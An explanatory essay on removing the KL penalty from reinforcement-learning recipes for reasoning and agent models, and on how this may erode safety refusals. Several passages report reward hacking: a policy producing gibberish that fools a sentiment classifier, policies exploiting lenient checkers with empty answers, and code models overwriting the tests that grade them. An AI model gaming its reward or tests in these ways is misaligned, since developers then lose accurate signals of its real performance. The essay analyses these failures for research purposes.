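# Training reasoning models without a KL penalty: drift from the reference model and its effect on safety

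## The KL penalty and the reference model

Developers usually build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to prompts. Each response receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Verifiable-reward RL, the usual training for "reasoning" models that work through maths and code, takes it from a program that checks the final answer or runs unit tests.

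RLHF recipes commonly included a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert recounts that many later reasoning recipes left the penalty out so that models would learn faster. The safety worry is that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might gradually stop refusing them if nothing in a later stage of training ties it to its earlier behaviour. Whether removing the penalty makes this more likely depends on what the penalty was doing, which is less than its name suggests.

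### Measuring distance from the reference

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. RL researchers call the model in training, seen as this probability distribution, the policy. The reference model is the copy from which they measure how far the policy has moved, and they usually freeze it at the start of training. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the probability under the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from policy to reference is then an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

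KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), with y drawn from π

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two ways of solving a problem, A and B, and the policy always uses A. Every response the policy writes is twice as probable as it was under the reference, so the divergence with the policy first is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With the reference first, the average runs over the reference's responses, half of which the policy never gives, so the divergence is infinite. The KL penalty puts the policy first, a direction often called reverse KL. Because it averages over what the policy writes, it penalizes the policy rather little for responses it has stopped giving.

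The training objective subtracts this distance from the reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over training prompts x and responses y from the policy, r is the reward, and the coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model.

The exact divergence can't be computed because it sums over all possible responses, so implementations estimate it from samples. The trainer takes a response sampled from the policy, computes the probability of each token under both models, and sums the differences in log-probability. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference contributes +0.69, and one with 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference contributes −0.69. This estimate is right on average but noisy. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) proposed a less noisy alternative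 in which each token contributes ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. This contribution is never negative, and for the same two tokens it is 0.19 and 0.31. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used the first estimate for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, and DeepSeek used Schulman's for its mathematics model.

The KL penalty can be added to training in two places. The older method adds it to the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on the modified reward r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). In token-level versions, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token.

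The penalty can also go in the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this arrangement along with the algorithm GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek's researchers kept the penalty out of the reward to avoid complicating this calculation, and added it to the loss as a separate term with β set to 0.04. Both placements are meant to optimise the objective above, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the GRPO version does not follow that objective's exact gradient.

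### Why RLHF needed it

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy optimized hard enough against it will produce strings that score well for no good reason. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The model produced the same gibberish for every passage, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% likely to be positive. The model still produced gibberish when they added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the output.

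*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where human raters judged only style. The penalty was therefore part of the task definition, because the reference model was supposed to supply whatever the reward left out.

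The strength of the penalty, β, had to be tuned. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reported poor human ratings at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments they set a target KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. Their controller compared the measured divergence with the target, clipped the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of that error. β could therefore change by at most 2% per step, rising when the policy was too far from the reference and falling when it was too close. They set targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptive writing. Such controllers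 are now mostly out of use. Lambert describes a return to a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, no penalty at all.

Verifiable rewards weaken the first part of this case. A program that compares an answer with the known solution has no training distribution for the policy to leave, so the policy has much less to exploit. Exploitation can still happen, though. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points to earlier experiments in which models gamed automatically checked constraints when the penalty was weak. The second part of the case still holds. A maths checker does not assess tone, honesty or refusals, so something other than the reward has to preserve them during the run.

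### The policy that the objective asks for

The objective has an exact solution, and it makes clear what the penalty would preserve if training worked perfectly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a compact derivation. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y), summing to one, that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

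Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since λ and β are the same for every response, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Exponentiating gives

π★(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the reference, multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β), and renormalise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. (The same formula is the starting point for direct preference optimization, DPO.) One property follows at once. Two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had under the reference.

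If the reference model answers a maths question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of each correct response by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of incorrect ones unchanged. Its success rate is therefore 0.2·exp(1/β) / (0.2·exp(1/β) + 0.8).

| β | Success rate at the optimum | Distance from the reference (nats) |
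|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| tending to 0 | tending to 100% | tending to 1.61 |

At β = 1, perfect success would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, which is worse than staying at the reference model, with a reward of 0.2 and no penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same movement is only 0.16, so the optimal policy makes almost all of it. The optimal success rate stays below 100% at any positive β, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in general. The proof splits the divergence into a part for the change in success rate, a part for changes among the correct responses, and a part for changes among the incorrect ones. At the optimum the last two parts are zero, so the policy differs from the reference model only in how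 often it is correct.

These figures are for the plain reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies a 0/1 reward signal, so the same β restrains the policy less. Mroueh derives a formula for the success rate after each round of training, assuming no clipping and perfect optimisation in every round. For a reference model with a 20% success rate and β = 1, the formula gives 75% after the first round and settles near 68%. The plain objective stops at 40%. Values of β from different recipes can't be compared without checking what β multiplies in each.

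### Near zero and exactly zero

As β tends to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which is the reference distribution with wrong answers removed and the probabilities of right ones rescaled to sum to one. If the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, 15% by method A and 5% by method B, the limiting policy uses A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Its KL divergence from the reference is log 5, or 1.61 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this filtered distribution as an explicit training target to keep the variety among correct answers that ordinary RL tends to lose.

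When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer singles out any such policy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a regularising term, every distribution that puts all its weight on correct responses is equally good. A policy that always uses method B is optimal, at 3.0 nats from the reference, and so is one that always gives the same peculiar correct answer, which the reference would have produced once in a million tries, at 13.8 nats. Which of these policies training approaches depends on the starting weights, the random samples, the learning rate and when the run is stopped. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the tendency to collapse onto a few outcomes to reward maximisation itself, which the KL term only counteracts.

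A tiny penalty is therefore sharply different from none mathematically, but the difference may not show up in a real run. At β = 0.001, the penalty separates the filtered reference from the one-in-a-million policy by only about 0.012 of reward, which could easily have no noticeable effect in a training run of ordinary length. *Echo Chamber* (2025) tested this range by running PPO on models of 150 million parameters, and found that β = 0 behaved much like the default of 0.001. Only a high coefficient changed which style of solution came to dominate. The models were tiny, however, and the comparison covered only the format and accuracy of maths answers, so it gives no information about behaviour on other prompts.

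Even a moderate penalty can fail to preserve variety, because reverse KL rises so little when the policy abandons some of the reference model's responses. Dropping half of the probability mass on correct responses adds 0.69 nats, which lowers the reward by less than 0.03 at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the divergence during continued training and describes this failure. The policy collapsed onto a few shortcut solutions already present in the reference, which raised reverse KL only slightly while forward KL climbed. Raising β to 1.0 penalised every deviation alike.

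### Clipping and on-policy sampling

Even without the penalty, two other features of the algorithms limit the policy's movement. They are easy to confuse with the penalty.

Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, not with the reference model. PPO and GRPO collect a batch of responses from the current policy, now labelled the old policy, and may then make several updates on that batch. For each token they compute the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the reward favours, moving further does not improve the objective. Each new batch resets the old policy to the current one, so changes can accumulate. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at 1% probability could reach 95% in twenty-five rounds without the ratio ever leaving that range. DeepSeekMath's run made a single update per batch, so the ratio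 was exactly one at the update and clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a KL penalty towards the reference model and a separate rule, also based on a KL divergence, that discards bad responses on which the current policy has moved too far from the policy that sampled them.

With on-policy sampling, the policy learns only from responses it wrote itself, so RL can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, so a one-in-a-million response would almost never appear. SFT, by contrast, can train a model towards text it would never have produced. Lambert argues that on-policy sampling biases RL towards solutions close to the starting model, even with no penalty in the objective. This bias doesn't set a fixed limit on drift, because as rare responses become common, the model can start to produce others that it almost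 never sampled before.

### Which prompts, and which reference

The objective is an average over the training prompts. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions related to two maths datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and the penalty compared the policy with the reference model on responses to those questions. No term in the objective measured how either model would respond to a request for help making a weapon. Because the same weights produce every answer, keeping the policy close to the reference on maths may well keep it close on other prompts too, but this effect is indirect and has to be measured.

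InstructGPT's RL stage lowered scores on public language benchmarks, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports an early attempt to reverse this with a stronger KL penalty. The researchers raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. The declines on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, remained, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the RL updates did reverse the declines. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how the penalty affects refusals, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model kept close to the reference on one set of prompts will stay close on another.

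A KL penalty can only preserve behaviour that the reference model already has. A base model, meaning a pretrained model with no instruction or safety tuning, has little safety behaviour to preserve; the InstructGPT researchers called the behaviour of base GPT-3 "poorly characterized". Ziegler and colleagues saw this limit by accident when a bug reversed their sentiment reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. Staying close to the reference kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content.

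If the reference model is safety-tuned, already trained to refuse or handle harmful requests, staying close to it can preserve its refusals. Instruction tuning alone doesn't guarantee that. InstructGPT's reference was an SFT model, but its developers prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, and the finished model answered some requests that might be harmful. The effect of setting β = 0 therefore depends on the starting model. A base model has few refusals to lose, but with a safety-tuned model, β = 0 removes the penalty for drifting from the behaviour that people worry about losing.

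## Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO: no penalty, starting from base models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that RL could teach a base model to reason at length without SFT first. It called the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it also ran the method on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The smaller run had a very light KL penalty. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), β was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Other groups then tried to reproduce the result. Two open recipes from March 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, also started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar or slightly better scores without a KL penalty. Together with a third paper from that month, which introduced the Dr. GRPO algorithm, they supplied the arguments that developers still cite for leaving the penalty out.

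### Open-Reasoner-Zero

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a training recipe with as few parts as possible. They collected about 129,000 maths and other reasoning questions, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their checker could not grade them well. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. They prompted the model to put its answer between tags but did not reward it separately for doing so. The base model mostly complied even before this training, and it soon learned to do so reliably.

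Open-Reasoner-Zero uses PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token the reward the response will receive. PPO normally blends these predictions over many tokens to estimate each token's advantage, or how much it helped, and two settings, λ and γ, control the blend. Hu and colleagues set both to 1, so the intermediate predictions cancel and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. If the critic predicted 0.3, the token's advantage is +0.7 when the answer is right and −0.3 when it is wrong.

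At each step, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 in all. The researchers made only one policy update on them, so clipping had no effect, as in DeepSeekMath's run. The main limits on how far the policy could move were therefore on-policy sampling and a small learning rate. The 32B model trained for 1,100 of these steps, on about nine million responses, before a final 100 steps on the questions that were hardest for it.

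The finished model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's version. It scored 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH500, which has competition-style problems, and 55.5% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap there is about a third of a problem, and the two models are effectively tied. Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* that steps are not comparable between recipes, because they depend on the batch size, the number of gradient updates and how well the data suits the model. The benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty either, since DeepSeek's run also differed in its algorithm and data.

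Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty by training their 7B model with different combinations of a KL term in the loss and a KL term in the reward, and with neither. They compared the runs by average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and by how much response length grew. They were wary of comparing training rewards because a penalty in the reward changes that number directly. The run with neither term had the best accuracy and the longest responses.

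The ablation shows that the penalty lowered reasoning scores with Hu and colleagues' settings and length of run, but not that the penalty is unnecessary in general. They treat the penalty as either on or off and don't discuss how the result depends on β, although a β of 1 constrains the policy far more than a β of 0.001. They also report that the KL terms slowed training down, and a slower run looks worse at any given step, whether or not it would have caught up later.

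An appendix describes the one experiment on the penalty that did not start from a base model. Hu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat model, that had undergone further SFT on STILL-2, a set of long worked solutions. They varied both λ and the KL terms, and found that training was steadiest and final performance best with λ at 1 and no KL term in the loss. They also report that a penalty in the reward interfered with reasoning in early experiments. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 Instruct to refuse harmful requests, so the reference model may have had refusals worth preserving, though the SFT on worked solutions could already have weakened them. Hu and colleagues report curves for training reward and response length, but did not check whether the model still refused harmful requests after training.

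Their other reasons are practical. A KL penalty requires a frozen copy of the model, which takes about 64 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters at two bytes each. That copy has to process every response the policy generates, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about a third as much arithmetic as a training update on the same text. The penalty also adds a coefficient to tune and code to maintain, and Hu and colleagues wanted a recipe that would scale. These reasons apply to any starting model, but a developer with a safety-tuned model also needs to know what behavior the penalty was preserving.

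### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discusses removing the penalty in one short paragraph. It says that RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving too far from the starting point, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning "can diverge significantly from the initial model, thus this restriction is not necessary".

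The change is easy to see in the objectives. For each question the policy writes G responses y₁ to y_G. For each token, let w be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that wrote the batch, and let A be the advantage of the response it belongs to. GRPO maximises the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

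where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. DAPO maximises the average of

(1/Σᵢ|yᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

and uses only questions on which some, but not all, of the G responses are correct. The reward for correctness is +1 or −1. That makes no difference by itself, because GRPO's normalisation turns +1/−1 and 1/0 into identical advantages.

DAPO removes the KL term and gives every token in the group equal weight. It also raises the upper clipping bound, ε_high, from 0.2 to 0.28, while ε_low stays at 0.2. The ByteDance team had seen the policy's output become nearly deterministic early in training, and blamed the upper bound for holding back unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can now rise to 1.28%, rather than 1.2%, before clipping stops rewarding further increases. At that rate, it could reach 95% in 19 batches instead of 25. DAPO makes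 16 updates on each batch, so its clipping does restrain the policy, unlike Open-Reasoner-Zero's. DAPO therefore loosened this restraint as well as removing the pull towards the reference model.

*DAPO* reports how much each of its changes contributed, starting from plain GRPO and adding one at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
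| Raise the upper clipping bound | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The table has no row for removing the KL penalty. The paper defines GRPO with a KL term, but its description of the baseline doesn't specify whether the term was active. Either the term was removed along with another change in one of the later rows, or all six runs lacked it, so the gain from 30 to 50 points is not evidence about the penalty's effect.

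One of the two claims behind the paragraph's argument is that long-reasoning models end up far from where they started. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba examined this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They took answers that the DAPO-trained model had written to AIME 2024 problems and compared its next-token probabilities at every token with those of the original Qwen2.5-32B. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that can't exceed log 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions, even though DAPO's objective doesn't reward staying close. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions.

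In SimpleRL, a recipe with a KL penalty and tighter clipping, the share of nearly unchanged positions was over 98%. The recipes differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the penalty. On a 7B model, the Alibaba researchers found that lowering ε_high from 0.28 to 0.2 alone made the changes sparser. Sparse changes can still matter. When the researchers let the base model write an answer but inserted a small fraction of tokens chosen by the RL model, the base model's accuracy rose towards the RL model's. A policy can evidently agree with its reference on most tokens and still behave very differently, so a low average divergence does not guarantee similar behavior.

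DAPO's claim holds in a modified form, because the divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the reproductions, puts DAPO's typical response length in training at around 5,000 tokens. If 17% of those tokens contribute 0.1 nats each, the total is 85 nats. In the plain objective, with DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, that would subtract 3.4 from the reward, more than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With β at 0.001, it would subtract 0.085. A penalty as strong as DeepSeekMath's might well prevent useful learning on long responses, which is a reason to reduce β, but setting it to zero requires a further argument.

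The paragraph also implies that nothing worth keeping is lost when the model diverges. This is quite plausible for a base model, since the training is meant to replace its short, often unhelpful answers. Lambert accepts the argument in this case, but the Interconnects review says that "the KL penalty could still be helpful" for verifiable-reward RL on an instruct model. The review doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that an instruct model has more behaviour worth keeping. DAPO's developers wanted the policy to diverge on competition maths, which is no reason to let it change on other prompts.

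Results from the same period also show that developers could keep the penalty and still get long reasoning from a base model. DeepSeek got its 47% with β at 0.001. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RL to a range of open base models that same month, kept the KL term in its GRPO objective. Zhang and colleagues list several projects that did well without the penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, and two that reported substantial improvements with it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. They conclude that the penalty may not be essential for large-scale RL. The evidence from spring 2025 supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that developers had to remove the penalty.

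### Dr. GRPO and the exact checker

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better argument for their decision to leave out the KL term. Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares a final answer with the known solution is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so the reward stays reliable however far the policy moves from the reference model. The paper is mainly about a different problem. It found that GRPO biases training by dividing by response length and by the group's standard deviation, and it proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes both divisions.

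They list savings in memory and computation as a further benefit, and suggest that removing the term "potentially" improves performance, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero. They set β to zero throughout and did not compare this with a nonzero β, so the two papers are not independent evidence that removing the term improves performance.

The reasoning about checkers is sound, but it covers only one of the penalty's two functions. The other is to preserve behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. The argument also depends on the checker being exact, and real checkers vary widely in how exact they are.

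Rule-based maths checkers make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) examined several popular checkers and found that they reject some correct answers because the form is unexpected, for example when the units differ. This wastes training signal but doesn't reward the policy for wrong answers. When the researchers used a trained model as the checker instead, RL became unstable as the policy learned to fool it. To avoid both problems, DAPO's developers had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program is unlikely to misread. For instance, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 became one that asks for k + m + n when the original answer is written as k − m√n, so the new answer is 19.

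A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, concludes that a policy's ability to exploit a systematic false positive depends on whether it can produce the output that triggers it. In one set of maths runs with a judge that returned only right or wrong, training collapsed for five of ten random seeds, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. In another study, on code, the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Within 100 steps of RL, two had begun to cheat, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

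The policy's drift can therefore matter even when a program or a judge assigns the reward, but a KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented these failures. Suppose a judge always accepts an empty response, and the reference model gives one once in ten thousand tries. A policy that always gives an empty response is then 9.2 nats from the reference. With a 0/1 reward and β at 0.04, the penalty is 0.37, so a policy still scores higher by cheating if it would otherwise get fewer than about 63% of answers right. With β at 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.01, which is too small to deter cheating. In the coding case, if the reference is the model that has already seen the cheating examples, the penalty for some cheating would be even smaller. Fixing the checker is a much better remedy than tuning β, and to that extent Liu and colleagues were right to emphasize the reward.

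### What the reference could have protected

None of the three papers reports a safety test. Hu and colleagues report results on AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500, GPQA Diamond, and two broad tests of knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. *DAPO* reports only AIME 2024, and Liu and colleagues used five maths benchmarks. Testing responses to harmful requests was feasible at the time. *DeepSeek-R1* compares released open and closed models on unsafe questions, with and without jailbreaking prompts, and reports that the jailbreaks made every model less safe.

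Open-Reasoner-Zero's results on two knowledge benchmarks are the closest thing to a test of forgetting. The 32B model scored 84.9% on MMLU, up from the base model's 83.3%, and 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, up from 55.1%. Training without a penalty evidently did not destroy the model's general knowledge. But careful reasoning, which the RL trained, also improves scores on both tests, so the gains could hide some loss of knowledge. There is also no matching result for a run with the penalty.

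The lack of safety tests on the main runs matters little for judging the KL penalty. In each run, the reference model was a base model with no safety tuning, so the researchers had no safety training to preserve when they set β to zero. A KL penalty could not have ensured that the resulting models were safe to release.

"Base model" is a slightly loose term here, though. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every test question like a chat model when given the question without a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on the five maths benchmarks this way, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included the usual four worked examples. The researchers suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer text in pretraining, and call these models "SFT-like". Such text could have included a few refusals, but the number is unknown, and any effect would be incidental and no substitute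 for deliberate safety training.

The case for setting β to zero is therefore strongest for a base model trained on maths with exact answers, but developers now encounter zero as a general default. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source library for training language models, gives β a default value of 0.0. It cites Open-Reasoner-Zero as finding that the KL term is not essential in GRPO, although that ablation used PPO, and cites DAPO and Dr. GRPO as evidence that omitting the term has become common. The first example on the page trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The library records the policy's divergence from the reference only when β is not zero, so developers who keep the default don't get this measurement of drift.

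## Skywork-OR1, GLM-5, Kimi and TMax: no penalty, starting from tuned models

Within two months of Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, other developers were setting β to zero on models that had already been fine-tuned, and by 2026 they were doing so on agents that used tools over many turns. These models could lose more through drift than a base model could. Developers gave other reasons for omitting the penalty: benchmark scores, training speed, and a new kind of instability that a reference model does little to fix.

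### Skywork-OR1

Most attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result had applied RL to base models, which left unclear how best to train a model that already reasoned at length. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI studied this question in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a series of smaller open models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses. RL on maths and coding questions raised the 7B model's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 43.6% to 57.5%, and the 32B model's from 57.8% to 72.8%.

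The released models were trained without a KL penalty because of an experiment on the 7B model. The Skywork-OR1 team trained in stages, raising the limit on response length at each one. They ran the first stage with the penalty coefficient β at 0.001 and the distilled model as the reference. They then ran the second stage twice from that checkpoint, once with β still at 0.001 and once with β at zero. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero, in effect undoing the first stage, and its AIME 2024 score levelled off.

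This effect is surprisingly strong for such a small β, which should not be enough to make the policy give up correct answers to return to the reference. The same β let the policy move away during the first stage, and He and colleagues don't explain the difference. They do describe one way a small penalty can have a larger effect. If the model gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, the reward gives no signal but a KL term still acts. However, they dropped such questions from their training batches, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

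The experiment covers one model, one nonzero β and one fixed reference. Replacing the reference with the first-stage checkpoint would also have removed the pull towards the original model, and DeepSeek had already done something similar every 400 steps. The result is good evidence that a fixed reference can hold back a multi-stage run, but weaker evidence against KL penalties in general.

Instead of the penalty, He and colleagues controlled entropy, the randomness of the policy's output. Whenever entropy fell below a target of 0.2, they switched on a bonus for randomness and raised its coefficient by 0.005 at each step until entropy recovered. The bonus keeps the policy trying different solutions, but it does not depend on the starting model. They also found that training went better with a single update per batch. With two or four updates, the later ones used samples generated before the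 policy changed, entropy collapsed within a few steps, and scores stopped improving steadily. Stale samples became a much larger problem once developers began training agents.

### The 2026 agent recipes

*GLM-5* (2026), by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model built to work as an agent. An agent issues a command or a search, reads the result and continues, sometimes for dozens of turns. The team first fine-tuned its base model on chat, reasoning, coding and agent data, then ran RL on reasoning, on agent tasks and finally on general conversation and writing. For reasoning RL, it used the loss from an earlier method, IcePop, but removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The team gives no other reason for removing the term and reports no ablation of the change.

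A KL penalty would be easiest to justify in the general RL stage, where learned reward models supply part of the score. The team warns that one type of reward model it uses is prone to exploitation. It doesn't give a separate loss for general RL, so it's unclear whether it brought back a KL term for that stage.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in 2025 and K3 in July 2026. According to Lambert, the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. The Kimi models are also tuned. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes several post-training stages, including joint RL with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds joint RL on text and images, and *Kimi K3* (2026) extends RL across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort.

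Of the three agent projects, only *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, including Lambert, 2026) reports what happened when it tried the KL penalty. The project trained small models to work in a computer terminal. Its main model started from Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba had already post-trained extensively, and was trained with RL without any additional SFT. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, rose from 21% to 33%.

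Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. In the June version of their report, Ivison and colleagues write that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward overall than runs without it. They chose β = 0. They describe this result in one sentence and don't give the coefficient, so readers can't tell from it how the trade-off varies with β.

Lower reward is also hard to interpret here. The June runs drew on a dataset of 14,600 tasks, each with an automatic check of the agent's work. Ivison and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit their original tasks. It classified 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% as leaking the answer. They then repaired 12,440 tasks, kept the 1,125 classified as clean, and dropped the other 1,036. Some of the reward lost to the penalty in June may therefore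 have been reward for incomplete work. Liu and colleagues had defended β = 0 on the grounds that a maths checker is exact, but that argument is much weaker for terminal tasks.

### Drift from the sampler

Large RL systems run the model in two separate programs, an inference engine that writes responses and a training engine that computes updates. In the simplest setup, they take turns, so every response comes from the latest policy. This works well for maths answers of similar length, but agent tasks may vary far more in length, and hardware would sit idle until the slowest one finished. The GLM-5 team and Ivison and colleagues therefore ran the engines asynchronously, so that the inference engine keeps writing while the training engine updates the policy. By the time a response reaches the training engine, the policy may be several updates ahead of the one that wrote it. Ivison and colleagues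 allowed a lag of up to four steps.

Even with identical weights, the two engines give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order calculations differently. Such differences can ruin a training run. GLM-5 selects which earlier tokens to attend to. When the GLM-5 team used a selection routine whose output could vary for the same input, performance dropped drastically after a few RL steps. Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's last layer at higher precision.

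Long tasks make these problems worse. Terminal tasks often took more than 20 turns, and Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 turns but saw none in pilot runs with fewer than five. Lambert concludes that the main failure in agent training is now drift from the sampler, meaning the policy and engine that produced the responses, rather than drift from the starting model. His conclusion is about what stops a run from working. Developers can see a collapse on the reward curve, but they will notice a gradual loss of refusals only if they test for it.

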